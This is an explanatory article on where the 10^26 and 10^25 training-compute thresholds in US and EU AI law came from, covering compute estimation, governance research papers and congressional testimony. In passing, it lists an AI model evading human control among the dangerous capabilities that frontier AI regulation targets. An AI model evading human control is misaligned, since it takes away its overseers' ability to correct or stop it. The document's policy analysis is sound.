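# Where the 10^26 and 10^25 training-compute thresholds in AI law came from

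## What a training-compute threshold is and which two numbers became law

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a legal duty or presumption applies to the model. During training, computers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set a threshold for the United States of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as much. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the EU's Parliament and Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

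### A total, not a speed

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, a format in which computers store decimals, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

Chip makers advertise a different figure, operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a specialised AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running continuously at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand to reach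 10^26.

Section 4.2 of the US order (Federal Register, 2023) set one limit of 10^26 total operations for a model and another of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, meaning a group of networked machines in one data centre. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

Reporters have confused total operations with operations per second. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the trigger for reporting as "10 to the 26th floating-point operations per second", which would be the combined speed of about 320 billion A100s. Tulane University's copy of the story lacks the words "per second", which makes the sentence correct. The mistake is easy to make because "FLOPs" can look like a plural or a speed. The LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use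 FLOP or FLOP/s instead* recommends "FLOP" for the number of operations and "FLOP/s" for the speed.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers usually estimate training compute instead of counting every operation. The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It lets a provider use either, or another method, if the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30%.

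One method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation always falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. In large training runs it is typically between 30% and 50%, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models.

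Llama 2, a language model that the US company Meta released in July 2023, is a convenient example because Meta published so much about it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest version took 1,720,320 A100-hours to train, which is the product N × L. That equals 6.2 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so at 312 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 1.9 × 10^24 operations. The hardware table doesn't list utilisation, so the formula gives a range, from 5.8 × 10^23 operations at 30% utilisation to 9.7 × 10^23 at 50%.

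The other method needs no information about chips. For a typical large language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the six comes from. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. For each layer of the model the backward pass involves two calculations, each about as long as the forward one, so it costs twice as much. Two operations forward and four backward make six.

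The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

This estimate falls within the range from the hardware method and implies that Meta's chips ran at about 43% of peak, which is typical. The agreement gives both estimates some support, because one uses recorded chip time and the other uses the size of the model and its data. On either estimate, Llama 2 was far below both legal thresholds. It would have needed about 12 times as much compute to reach 10^25 and about 120 times as much to reach 10^26.

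The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi came closer with Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine running at 10^15 operations per second performs in a day, so the reported total is also 3.8 × 10^24. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper probably used the same formula. Its totals for two smaller Falcon models also equal 6 × P × D. In November 2023 the paper called Falcon-180B the largest openly documented pretraining run, and the run used a little over a third of the EU's number and about a twenty-seventh of the American one.

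The same arithmetic gives the time a cluster would need to reach each threshold. The Falcon team used up to 4,096 A100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would take seven and a half months to reach 10^25 and more than six years to reach 10^26. Nvidia's newer H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the value the Commission uses in its worked examples. At the same utilisation, 25,000 H100s would reach 10^25 in twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold rise, the gap between the two thresholds, takes about nineteen months.

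Neither formula specifies which computation to include. Most of it goes into pretraining, the long initial run on general data. Developers then adjust the model with shorter runs, known as fine-tuning. These usually add about 1% to the pretraining total, and the most they added in any ordinary case known to Heim and Koessler was 14%. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because re-measuring a model after every adjustment would be impractical. The Commission's cumulative total also includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, but it excludes failed experiments and safety testing. It counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. A model can therefore have different totals under different rules, but the choice of rule will rarely determine whether a model near 10^25 crosses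 the threshold unless its developer relies heavily on synthetic data or on long training after the initial run.

Outsiders' estimates are much less certain. When a developer publishes neither its hardware nor its data, Epoch AI marks its estimate of the training compute "speculative" and allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction, which is larger than the tenfold gap between the two legal thresholds.

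### Why regulators can use the total before a model exists

Laws can use a count of arithmetic operations as a threshold because the count is related to what a model can do. Scaling laws are measured patterns in this relationship. As compute, data and model size grow, a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Researchers at first thought that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. Later work found that model size and the amount of data should grow together, and Almazrouei and colleagues followed that later approach. A developer must fix the model size, data and hardware budget before a large run starts, so it can calculate the training compute in advance and use scaling laws to estimate roughly how good the model will be. Tests of dangerous abilities need a finished or half-finished model, so a compute threshold lets a law require,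 say, stronger security against theft while training is still under way. Predictions from scaling laws are more reliable for loss than for practical abilities, which sometimes improve suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They describe their rental price as optimistic, and the estimates exclude staff and all the experiments before the final run. Even at these prices, a threshold in this range doesn't affect university groups and most small companies, which makes it easier to defend politically and cheaper to enforce.

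### What a threshold can trigger

Crossing a threshold has no consequence until a law attaches one, and the possible consequences differ a great deal in weight.

The US order required companies developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies did not need permission to train or release the model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry. President Donald Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

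The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities high enough to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider may contest the classification by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers who neglect them since 2 August 2026.

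A licence requirement would go further, since a developer would need official approval before training or releasing a model above the threshold. Neither the 2023 order nor the AI Act created one, and the idea remains contentious in Washington. A June 2026 order on voluntary testing of new models rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

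The strictest consequence is a ban or cap, under which nobody may train a model above the line, either permanently or until a certain date. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses domestic rules of roughly this kind, which would control when developers may build AI above a specified level. It defines that level by capability, but a legislator could just as easily set a cap by the number of training operations.

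Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so that heavy burdens fall on fewer developers. The two laws did the opposite, with the EU placing the heavier duties at the lower number, 10^25, and the United States asking only for information at the higher one, 10^26. Developers' right to contest the EU's presumption reduces this contrast but doesn't remove it. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how strict a rule is, and proposing 10^26 as the trigger for a licence was very different from proposing it as the trigger for a report.

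### The question of the numbers

The EU's threshold is still 10^25 operations, and California and New York have since set theirs at 10^26, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. Current models still fall on both sides of the higher threshold. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations.

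People chose both numbers, and neither follows from the arithmetic. The formulas work equally well at 3 × 10^25, and the scaling curves for loss run smoothly through both thresholds, with no bend to mark where a model becomes dangerous. The idea of using training compute as a legal trigger may have come from different people than the specific numbers did, so the two need separate histories. Who first proposed that governments regulate by training compute, who proposed 10^26 and 10^25, and why did they choose those figures?

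## The research papers that proposed computing power as a basis for regulation

Researchers spent about five years building the case for computing power as a basis for AI regulation before either law set a threshold. The case depends on two claims that at first came from different people. The first is that a model's training compute is a rough guide to how capable it will be, and the second is that governments can monitor and control computer hardware more easily than software or data. A compute threshold needs both, because regulators must be able to check how much compute a model used, and that amount must indicate something about the model's capabilities.

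### Two arguments from 2018

The best-known early measurement is in *AI and compute*, a blog post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote for OpenAI in May 2018. *AI and compute* estimated the computing power used to train well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played the board game Go. The largest totals had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, would have increased them about sevenfold.

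AI improves through better algorithms, more data and more compute. Amodei and Hernandez tracked compute because they thought it was the only one of the three that was easy to quantify. They counted the operations used to train a single model, which they considered more likely to track how powerful the best models are than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre. The executive order and the AI Act use the same quantity.

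OpenAI's researchers got 4.7 × 10^17 operations for AlexNet by counting them directly, and about 5 × 10^17 from chip time, assuming 33% utilisation. A 300,000-fold increase on the first figure puts the largest run of 2017 at roughly 1.4 × 10^23, about a seventieth of the later legal threshold of 10^25. The post put growth at around tenfold a year, and at that pace the largest runs would have passed 10^25 in 2019 and 10^26 in 2020. Growth turned out to be slower. Epoch AI later estimated it at 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling every five and a half months.

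Amodei and Hernandez also listed counterexamples in the post, important results that had needed little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its training run used about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of 10^25. Amodei and Hernandez wanted governments to prepare for much more capable systems, and a later addendum called for more public money for academic AI research. They didn't suggest that anyone should have to report a training run or get permission for one.

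The argument about control appeared slightly earlier, in Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2018. Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained that most writing on the subject treated computing power only as what had made recent progress possible. He looked instead at who designs chips, who makes them and where. He concluded that hardware comes from fewer places than software and data, is easier to monitor and is harder to hide from a government that wants to regulate it. Companies and professional bodies were then writing ethical principles for AI. Hwang expected these to become harder to enforce as more people gained the ability to use the technology, and suggested that hardware policy could partly make up for this.

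The tools Hwang had in mind were export controls, trade policy, support for a domestic chip industry, and standards for the design of AI hardware. These act on chips and chip makers, and none requires counting the operations in a training run. Hwang also warned that the opportunity might not last. Researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples or to reuse what a model had learned on another task, and either could reduce the need for compute. Uncertain access to chips would give developers another reason to find methods that needed fewer of them. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because a fixed number of operations produces more capability as methods improve.

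### Measurement becomes a policy proposal

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted AI companies to make claims that outsiders could check, and saw compute records as one way to check them. For example, an auditor might notice that a company had far more computing power than it had reported using on the project under review, and so discover undisclosed work.

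They recommended only that one or more AI laboratories estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. They declined to call for uniform, comprehensive reporting because it would cost money, its benefits were unclear and nobody had settled who should see the results. Companies would want to protect commercial secrets, and government laboratories would have security concerns.

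Brundage and colleagues also pointed out that the field had no standard way to measure computing power. A project might combine several kinds of chip or start from a model someone else had trained. Chips also work on numbers of different lengths, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less hardware than multiplying two 64-bit ones, although each counts as one operation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines settle this last question by counting every operation equally.

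Still, the 2020 report already contained much of a workable reporting system. Most large-scale AI work was moving into a small number of very large data centres, so a few companies could apply a reporting standard to much of the field. Brundage and colleagues considered cloud providers, which rent out computing power, especially promising because one provider serves many customers, including large AI laboratories. Some providers already ran "Know Your Customer" checks to verify whom they were dealing with, and could extend them to cover the misuse of AI.

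Also in 2020, Ben Buchanan described modern AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Buchanan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that published the paper, and later advised the White House on AI while officials were preparing the executive order. Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and the paper's contribution was to offer the division to national security policymakers. CSET has used the same three-part formula to explain the rivalry between the United States and China.

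The triad doesn't rank compute above the other two inputs, but compute is fairly clearly the easiest for a government to control, since people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and can't copy a chip. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of high-performance chips to China. Those rules cover which hardware a buyer may have, regardless of how many operations anyone performs with it, so they differ from a limit on total training compute, even though both are called "compute governance".

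CSET's researchers also doubted that compute would keep driving progress as it had. They argued that the 3.4-month doubling OpenAI had measured was unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties. If so, progress would increasingly have to come from the other two parts of the triad, and a regulator who watched only compute would miss more of it.

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark gave a general reason for reporting in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that governments were struggling partly because they lacked detailed and timely information, and that companies could take advantage of that ignorance. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI research, its uses and its effects. The proposal covers much more than compute, and one of its examples is the use of publication records to compare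 countries' strengths. Whittlestone was later one of six lead authors on the 2023 paper that applied such monitoring to large training runs.

### Shavit's unfilled blank

A reporting duty works only if somebody can tell when a developer has failed to report. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, addressed this problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* in March 2023, seven months before the executive order. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind laboratory trained in 2022.) Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to detect a forbidden training run even if a government was trying to conceal it.

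Under this system, software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and match each saved copy to a recorded run by confirming that the recorded steps would have produced those parameters. A copy with no matching record would point to a hidden run. The countries that make AI chips would also track them through the supply chain, so that nobody could build up an undeclared stock. Much of the checking would use encrypted summaries, so a developer could prove compliance without handing over its data or its model.

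Shavit based his proposal on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but enriching it for a bomb requires running them for longer and in a different arrangement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore have to establish how a plant has used its centrifuges. Large AI data centres pose a similar difficulty because the same machines can produce a harmful model or a useful one.

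Once inspectors could verify a training run, governments could enforce several kinds of rule. Shavit listed reporting requirements for large runs, bans or approval requirements for runs likely to produce dangerous models, and duties to add safety measures to a finished model. Rules could use total training compute, among other properties, because it had proved to be an indicator of capability. Shavit wrote the threshold as "X FLOPs" instead of proposing a number. Shavit thought rule-makers should choose thresholds according to the capabilities that would result, but scaling laws couldn't yet predict those reliably, so Shavit left the search for a principled way to set a threshold to future research.

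Shavit's design limits how low the threshold can be. Inspectors would monitor only specialised data-centre chips, partly because policing people's home computers would be unacceptable. Companies had also already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Because anyone could train a small model on this unmonitored hardware, inspectors could reliably detect only runs above a certain size, and a threshold below that size would be unenforceable. This is a reason to set a high threshold even if smaller models were known to be dangerous.

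### Why chips are easier to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for regulating AI through hardware. It came out on 14 February 2024, after Biden had signed the executive order and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so the published paper can't have influenced either number. Its main argument was already circulating, however. In March 2023, Shavit cited concurrent work by Sastry and others, and described it as identifying the attributes that make compute a uniquely useful lever. Lennart Heim, the second author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford, and also co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute thresholds that supplied many of the definitions above.

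Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a practical basis for regulation. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because suppliers can refuse to provide chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models spread easily once they are out. It is quantifiable, so people can measure it, report it and check the reports. Its supply is concentrated, because a handful of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the manufacture of the machines that print the finest circuits.

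A compute threshold depends on some of these properties more than others. It can't work unless compute is quantifiable, and detectability helps a government catch a developer who doesn't report. Excludability and concentrated supply matter much more for export controls, licences and caps, which only work if the government can stop someone. The US reporting requirement barely needed them. So a person could accept the case for counting operations and reject the case for controlling who gets chips.

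Sastry and colleagues call compute easy to measure, which seems to conflict with the 2020 list of difficulties in measuring it. Both assessments can be right, because researchers need precise counts to compare two projects, while applying a legal threshold requires them only for models close to it. For those models, a developer has some freedom to argue about the count.

Their paper also discusses twelve ways governments could use these properties, including mandatory reports of training compute from cloud providers and developers, an international register of AI chips, and "compute caps" enforced through physical limits on how chips connect. The co-authors disagreed over which of these, if any, would be desirable. They warn that such measures could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone and review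 their controls periodically. They credit Hwang as one of the first to draw attention to compute's importance for governance.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, was warier of using compute as a basis for regulation. *Computational Power and AI*, which it published in September 2023, called for any intervention on compute to be carefully calibrated and to draw on the past decade's research into AI's effects.

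### *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023

The paper closest to the executive order in both date and content is Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), *Frontier AI Regulation*. It has 24 authors. Several came from GovAI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Shavit, by then on contract to OpenAI, was also an author, as were academics, two lawyers from Akin Gump, and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, who later became a prominent critic of compute thresholds. A first-page note says that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

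Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon and evading human control. The word "could" matters because in July 2023 the researchers thought no broadly capable model had reached that level of danger, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

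They give three reasons for wanting rules that begin before a model's release:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them. Users keep finding new abilities in released models, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step.
- Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely available.
- Models spread quickly. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its parameters online without permission. A thief could also take a model before its developer had released it.

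The point about theft matters most for the history of compute thresholds because it is a reason to impose duties during training, before anyone can test the finished model.

Their proposed system has three parts. Expert bodies, with input from industry, academia and civil society, would develop safety standards. Registration and reporting requirements would let regulators see what developers were doing. Governments would also need ways to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences. They compare the reporting requirements to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose financial information in annual and quarterly reports. They also stress that regulators must protect the information they receive, because government records on the most advanced models would be a target for theft.

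Anderljung and colleagues are more cautious about licences than about reporting requirements. They compare licensing with the permissions that drug makers, airlines and banks need, and they quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who had called for a licensing regime. But they would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and they thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could create excessive burdens. The executive order has much in common with their registration and reporting proposal and contains no licence requirement, but this similarity alone doesn't show that the White House drew on the paper.

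Critics of this kind of proposal can point out that some of its authors worked for companies that the rules would cover, and that incumbents can benefit from rules that make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this, listing concentration of power and regulatory capture (a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees) among the risks. But mandatory reporting gives a company little protection from rivals, and a threshold that only very expensive models can reach exempts most of those rivals.

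The authors disagreed about what "frontier" should mean. Some preferred to define frontier development by novelty, as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. A law could apply this definition by covering models that use more training compute than any system already in use, so nobody would first have to judge whether a model was likely to be dangerous. The risk-based definition ties the law to its purpose, public safety, but requires the judgement that is hardest to make in advance.

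The disagreement over what "frontier" means affects how the threshold should change. If it means new, the threshold should rise whenever someone trains a larger model. If it means dangerous, the threshold should stay near the level where danger begins and fall as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. A fixed threshold can satisfy both sides at first if it is above the compute used to train any existing model, but they will later want to move it in opposite directions.

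### The figure in Appendix A

The number 10^26 appears in the paper's appendix, where Anderljung and colleagues discuss how to turn their concept into a legal definition. They say the definition should cover a model only if there is good reason to think it dangerous, and that developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model is covered. They suggest that a definition could therefore rely on the inputs to training, such as data, algorithms and compute, instead of test results from a finished model.

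They find problems with each of the other ways of drawing the line that they consider. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but the regulator might lengthen the list over time, and the list alone wouldn't identify which planned models would have those capabilities. A definition could refer to how broad a model's training data is, but "broad" is hard to define. They say that no rigorous method exists for predicting which planned models will be dangerous, and that they "do not have a definite recommendation".

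The first and simplest option in the paper is to treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, as having the potential to show sufficiently dangerous capabilities. According to the paper, this rule would be simple and objective, developers could apply it before training, and anyone who can afford to cross the threshold can probably afford to comply.

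The figure appears again a little later, where Anderljung and colleagues suggest that an initial blanket exemption for models with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" could be appropriate, mainly to reassure small companies and universities. An exemption is weaker than a trigger, because a regulator might still decide that many models above the line need no oversight. The US order went further and used the number as a trigger, and the AI Act's presumption at 10^25 works in a similar way.

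Neither passage explains why the example is 10^26 and not, say, 3 × 10^25, but two footnotes come closer. Anderljung and colleagues say in the main text that an initial way to find the most advanced models might be to look for those trained with a very large amount of compute. They add in a footnote that this could mean more compute than any model to date had used, and that estimates suggest 10^26 operations would exceed that level. In an appendix footnote, they estimate that the compute alone for such a run would cost nearly $100 million or more. A year later, Heim and Koessler gave a somewhat lower figure of about $70 million.

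These two remarks are the best evidence in the pre-2024 research literature for why someone might choose 10^26. The number was higher than the compute any existing model was thought to have used, and reaching it was so expensive that only a few companies could. This fits with the authors' other views. If no existing model is dangerous enough to regulate but the next generation might be, it makes sense to put a provisional threshold just above the largest existing model, and 10^26 is the first power of ten above it. This reconstruction combines separate remarks. The figure follows from the state of the industry in mid-2023, and the authors never argue that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26.

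The researchers also acknowledged that a fixed threshold could fail, because algorithmic efficiency improves and models below the threshold become more capable each year. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold automatically, using a formula based on how new models perform in standard tests, much as US law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation.

A second weakness concerns models whose parameters are public. A developer could release a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold, and somebody else could continue training it until the total exceeded the threshold. The paper suggests light requirements on the release of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26, that would mean models down to 10^25 or 10^24. The EU's number falls inside this range, but the suggestion concerns only open release, with no sign of a general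 threshold at 10^25. The paper describes its discussion as most directly applicable to the United States, and it avoids the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's legislation.

One alternative considered in this research was for the law to cover only models likely to outperform those that tests had already shown to be safe. Unlike a fixed threshold, this would narrow the regulated class as knowledge improved. But the comparison would be difficult, because a new model might use less compute than a safe one and still be more capable if it had a better algorithm or better data, and the developer might regard those details as trade secrets. A regulator can more easily check how many operations were used in training.

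### How much the papers can prove

Two more publications appeared in October 2023, the month of the executive order. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for GovAI, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify the customers who buy the most computing power, as banks must identify their clients. Their proposal developed the 2020 suggestion about cloud providers. Helen Toner of CSET and Tim Fist of CNAS, who had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, published *Regulating the AI Frontier*, about the choices involved in designing rules for the most advanced models. Both came out too late to be strong evidence of where the order's provisions came from, although people in Washington may well have heard the arguments earlier.

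The papers show when each idea appeared. Training compute had a standard unit of measurement by 2018, detailed compute accounting was a policy recommendation by 2020, and reporting requirements for large training runs were on Shavit's list by March 2023. The figure 10^26 appeared in print as an example in July 2023, three months before the president signed an order containing the same figure. RAND and CNAS also put compute-based proposals directly to the US government that year, which gave officials a more direct route to the idea than an academic appendix.

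The papers also come from a small group, so when several of them recommend the same thing, they shouldn't be counted as independent judgements. Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2020 report and the 2024 paper on computing power. *Frontier AI Regulation* shares six of its 24 authors with the 2024 paper, and its acknowledgements thank Hwang, Heim, Sastry, Toner and Clark. But a small group whose members know one another and work at think tanks, AI companies and universities could plausibly bring an idea to officials quickly.

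This doesn't prove that anyone drafting the order took the number from the paper. The drafters could easily have arrived on their own at a round power of ten just above the training compute of the largest known model, and Anderljung and colleagues worked from public estimates that any official could have consulted. The order also sets a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, which has no counterpart in the appendix that mentions 10^26. Somebody took that figure from another source or worked it out, and could have done the same with 10^26.

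## How the figure 10^26 appears in US proposals from April to October 2023

The number 10^26 reached Congress before it appeared in the research literature. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, suggested it to a House committee on 22 June 2023, the month before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out. Two months earlier, he had given a Senate subcommittee the figure 10^27, but in a different unit. An unsigned memo on AI licensing contains the same 10^27. Comparing these texts with the executive order requires converting the units and noting what each author wanted the number to trigger.

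### An unsigned memo on licensing

The memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, is a Google document that bears no author's name and no date. Whoever wrote it wanted the US government to license the most powerful AI systems at three stages:

- **Hardware.** The government would track advanced AI chips, and anyone gathering a critical mass of them, for example more than 1,000, would need a licence.
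- **Creation.** A developer would need a licence for a large training run, for example one of more than 10^27 bit operations. The author described this as "just beyond the current frontier" and put the cost at more than $10 million.
- **Proliferation.** A developer would need a licence to publish a finished model or offer it to users. The number of parameters could serve as a simple trigger, and the author noted that a few dozen models already had more than 100 billion.

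The stages back one another up. Publishing a model is as easy as uploading a file, so a government that waits until then has little hope of stopping anyone. Controls on training fail if developers have hardware the government doesn't know about. The author also expected some developers to split a run into segments that each stayed below the threshold, which was a reason to check finished models too.

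References in the memo place the surviving version between April and July 2023, though someone could have edited the Google document later. The memo cites an April paper in which researchers had GPT-4 plan and carry out chemistry experiments, and it describes LLaMA as Meta's most recent powerful model, which was true only until Llama 2 came out in July. These references don't show whether the memo came before or after Matheny's first testimony, on 19 April.

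The memo's author is unknown, but the text is clearly connected to RAND. Matheny's April testimony contains the same three numbers. In September, Jeff Alstott, another RAND researcher, warned the Senate that AI could speed the spread of several kinds of weapon, "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". The memo contains nearly the same sentence, with "will" where Alstott wrote "could". Either the same people worked on both texts or one borrowed from the other.

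Others besides RAND proposed the general scheme. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on 17 April, recommended tracking advanced chips and licensing both big clusters and the development of frontier models. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and sat on Anthropic's board. The post gives no count of operations, but a passage on export controls for AI models refers to the compute that $1 billion could buy. At the rental price Heim and Koessler later used, that would be about 1.4 × 10^27 ordinary operations, roughly fourteen times the order's threshold. Muehlhauser did not claim any of the twelve ideas as original and reported that experts had begun drafting the details of most of them. The memo could be one of those drafts, but nothing confirms this.

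It is just as uncertain how widely the memo circulated. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list last updated on 10 July 2023, covers dozens of proposals but doesn't include the memo by title, although one entry refers to unnamed private lists and works in progress. A year later, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) defined "AI Oversight" by the same three stages, with the labels Hardware, Creation and Proliferation. The scheme had evidently spread among people working on AI policy by then. It is unknown whether any White House official read the memo in 2023.

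### RAND's figures in April and June

On 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) gave the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee a list of actions the Defense Department could take. One was to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, such as those with more than 1,000 chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters, respectively. These are the memo's numbers, but Matheny proposed a duty to report instead of the memo's licence.

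On 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) made nearly the same recommendation to the House science committee. The figures for chips and parameters were unchanged, but the figure for training runs was now 10^26 operations, without the word "bit", and the recommendation no longer included the Defense Production Act. The change of audience may explain why the Act was left out, since Matheny was now addressing what the whole federal government could do, and told the members that the ideas fell within their committee's jurisdiction. It doesn't explain the new figure for training runs, and the written testimony gives no reason for it.

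Matheny gave no figure for chips or parameters at the hearing. The transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has only the example of models "involving over 10 to the 26th operations". The three measures would have covered very different sets of models. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, as much data as Meta used for Llama 2, takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of 10^26. Falcon-180B would have far exceeded the parameter threshold while using a twenty-seventh of the compute threshold. The parameter trigger would therefore have covered dozens of existing models, while the compute trigger was meant for models that didn't exist yet.

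Matheny's testimony came before *Frontier AI Regulation*, but that doesn't show who had the figure first. Drafts of the paper were circulating before publication, and Matheny may have seen one or discussed the number with the people writing it. People worried about AI were also using the figure online, apparently as early as May, when one of them suggested capping training runs at 10^26 operations for 2023 and doubling the cap every year.

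### Are 10^27 bit operations and 10^26 operations the same threshold?

A bit operation count weights each operation by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations and multiplying two 32-bit numbers counts as 32. Dividing the count by that length gives the number of ordinary operations. US export controls on AI chips already used a measure of this kind, which gave people in Washington a reason to count bit operations.

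| Bits per number | 10^27 bit operations in ordinary operations | 10^26 ordinary operations in bit operations |
|---|---|---|
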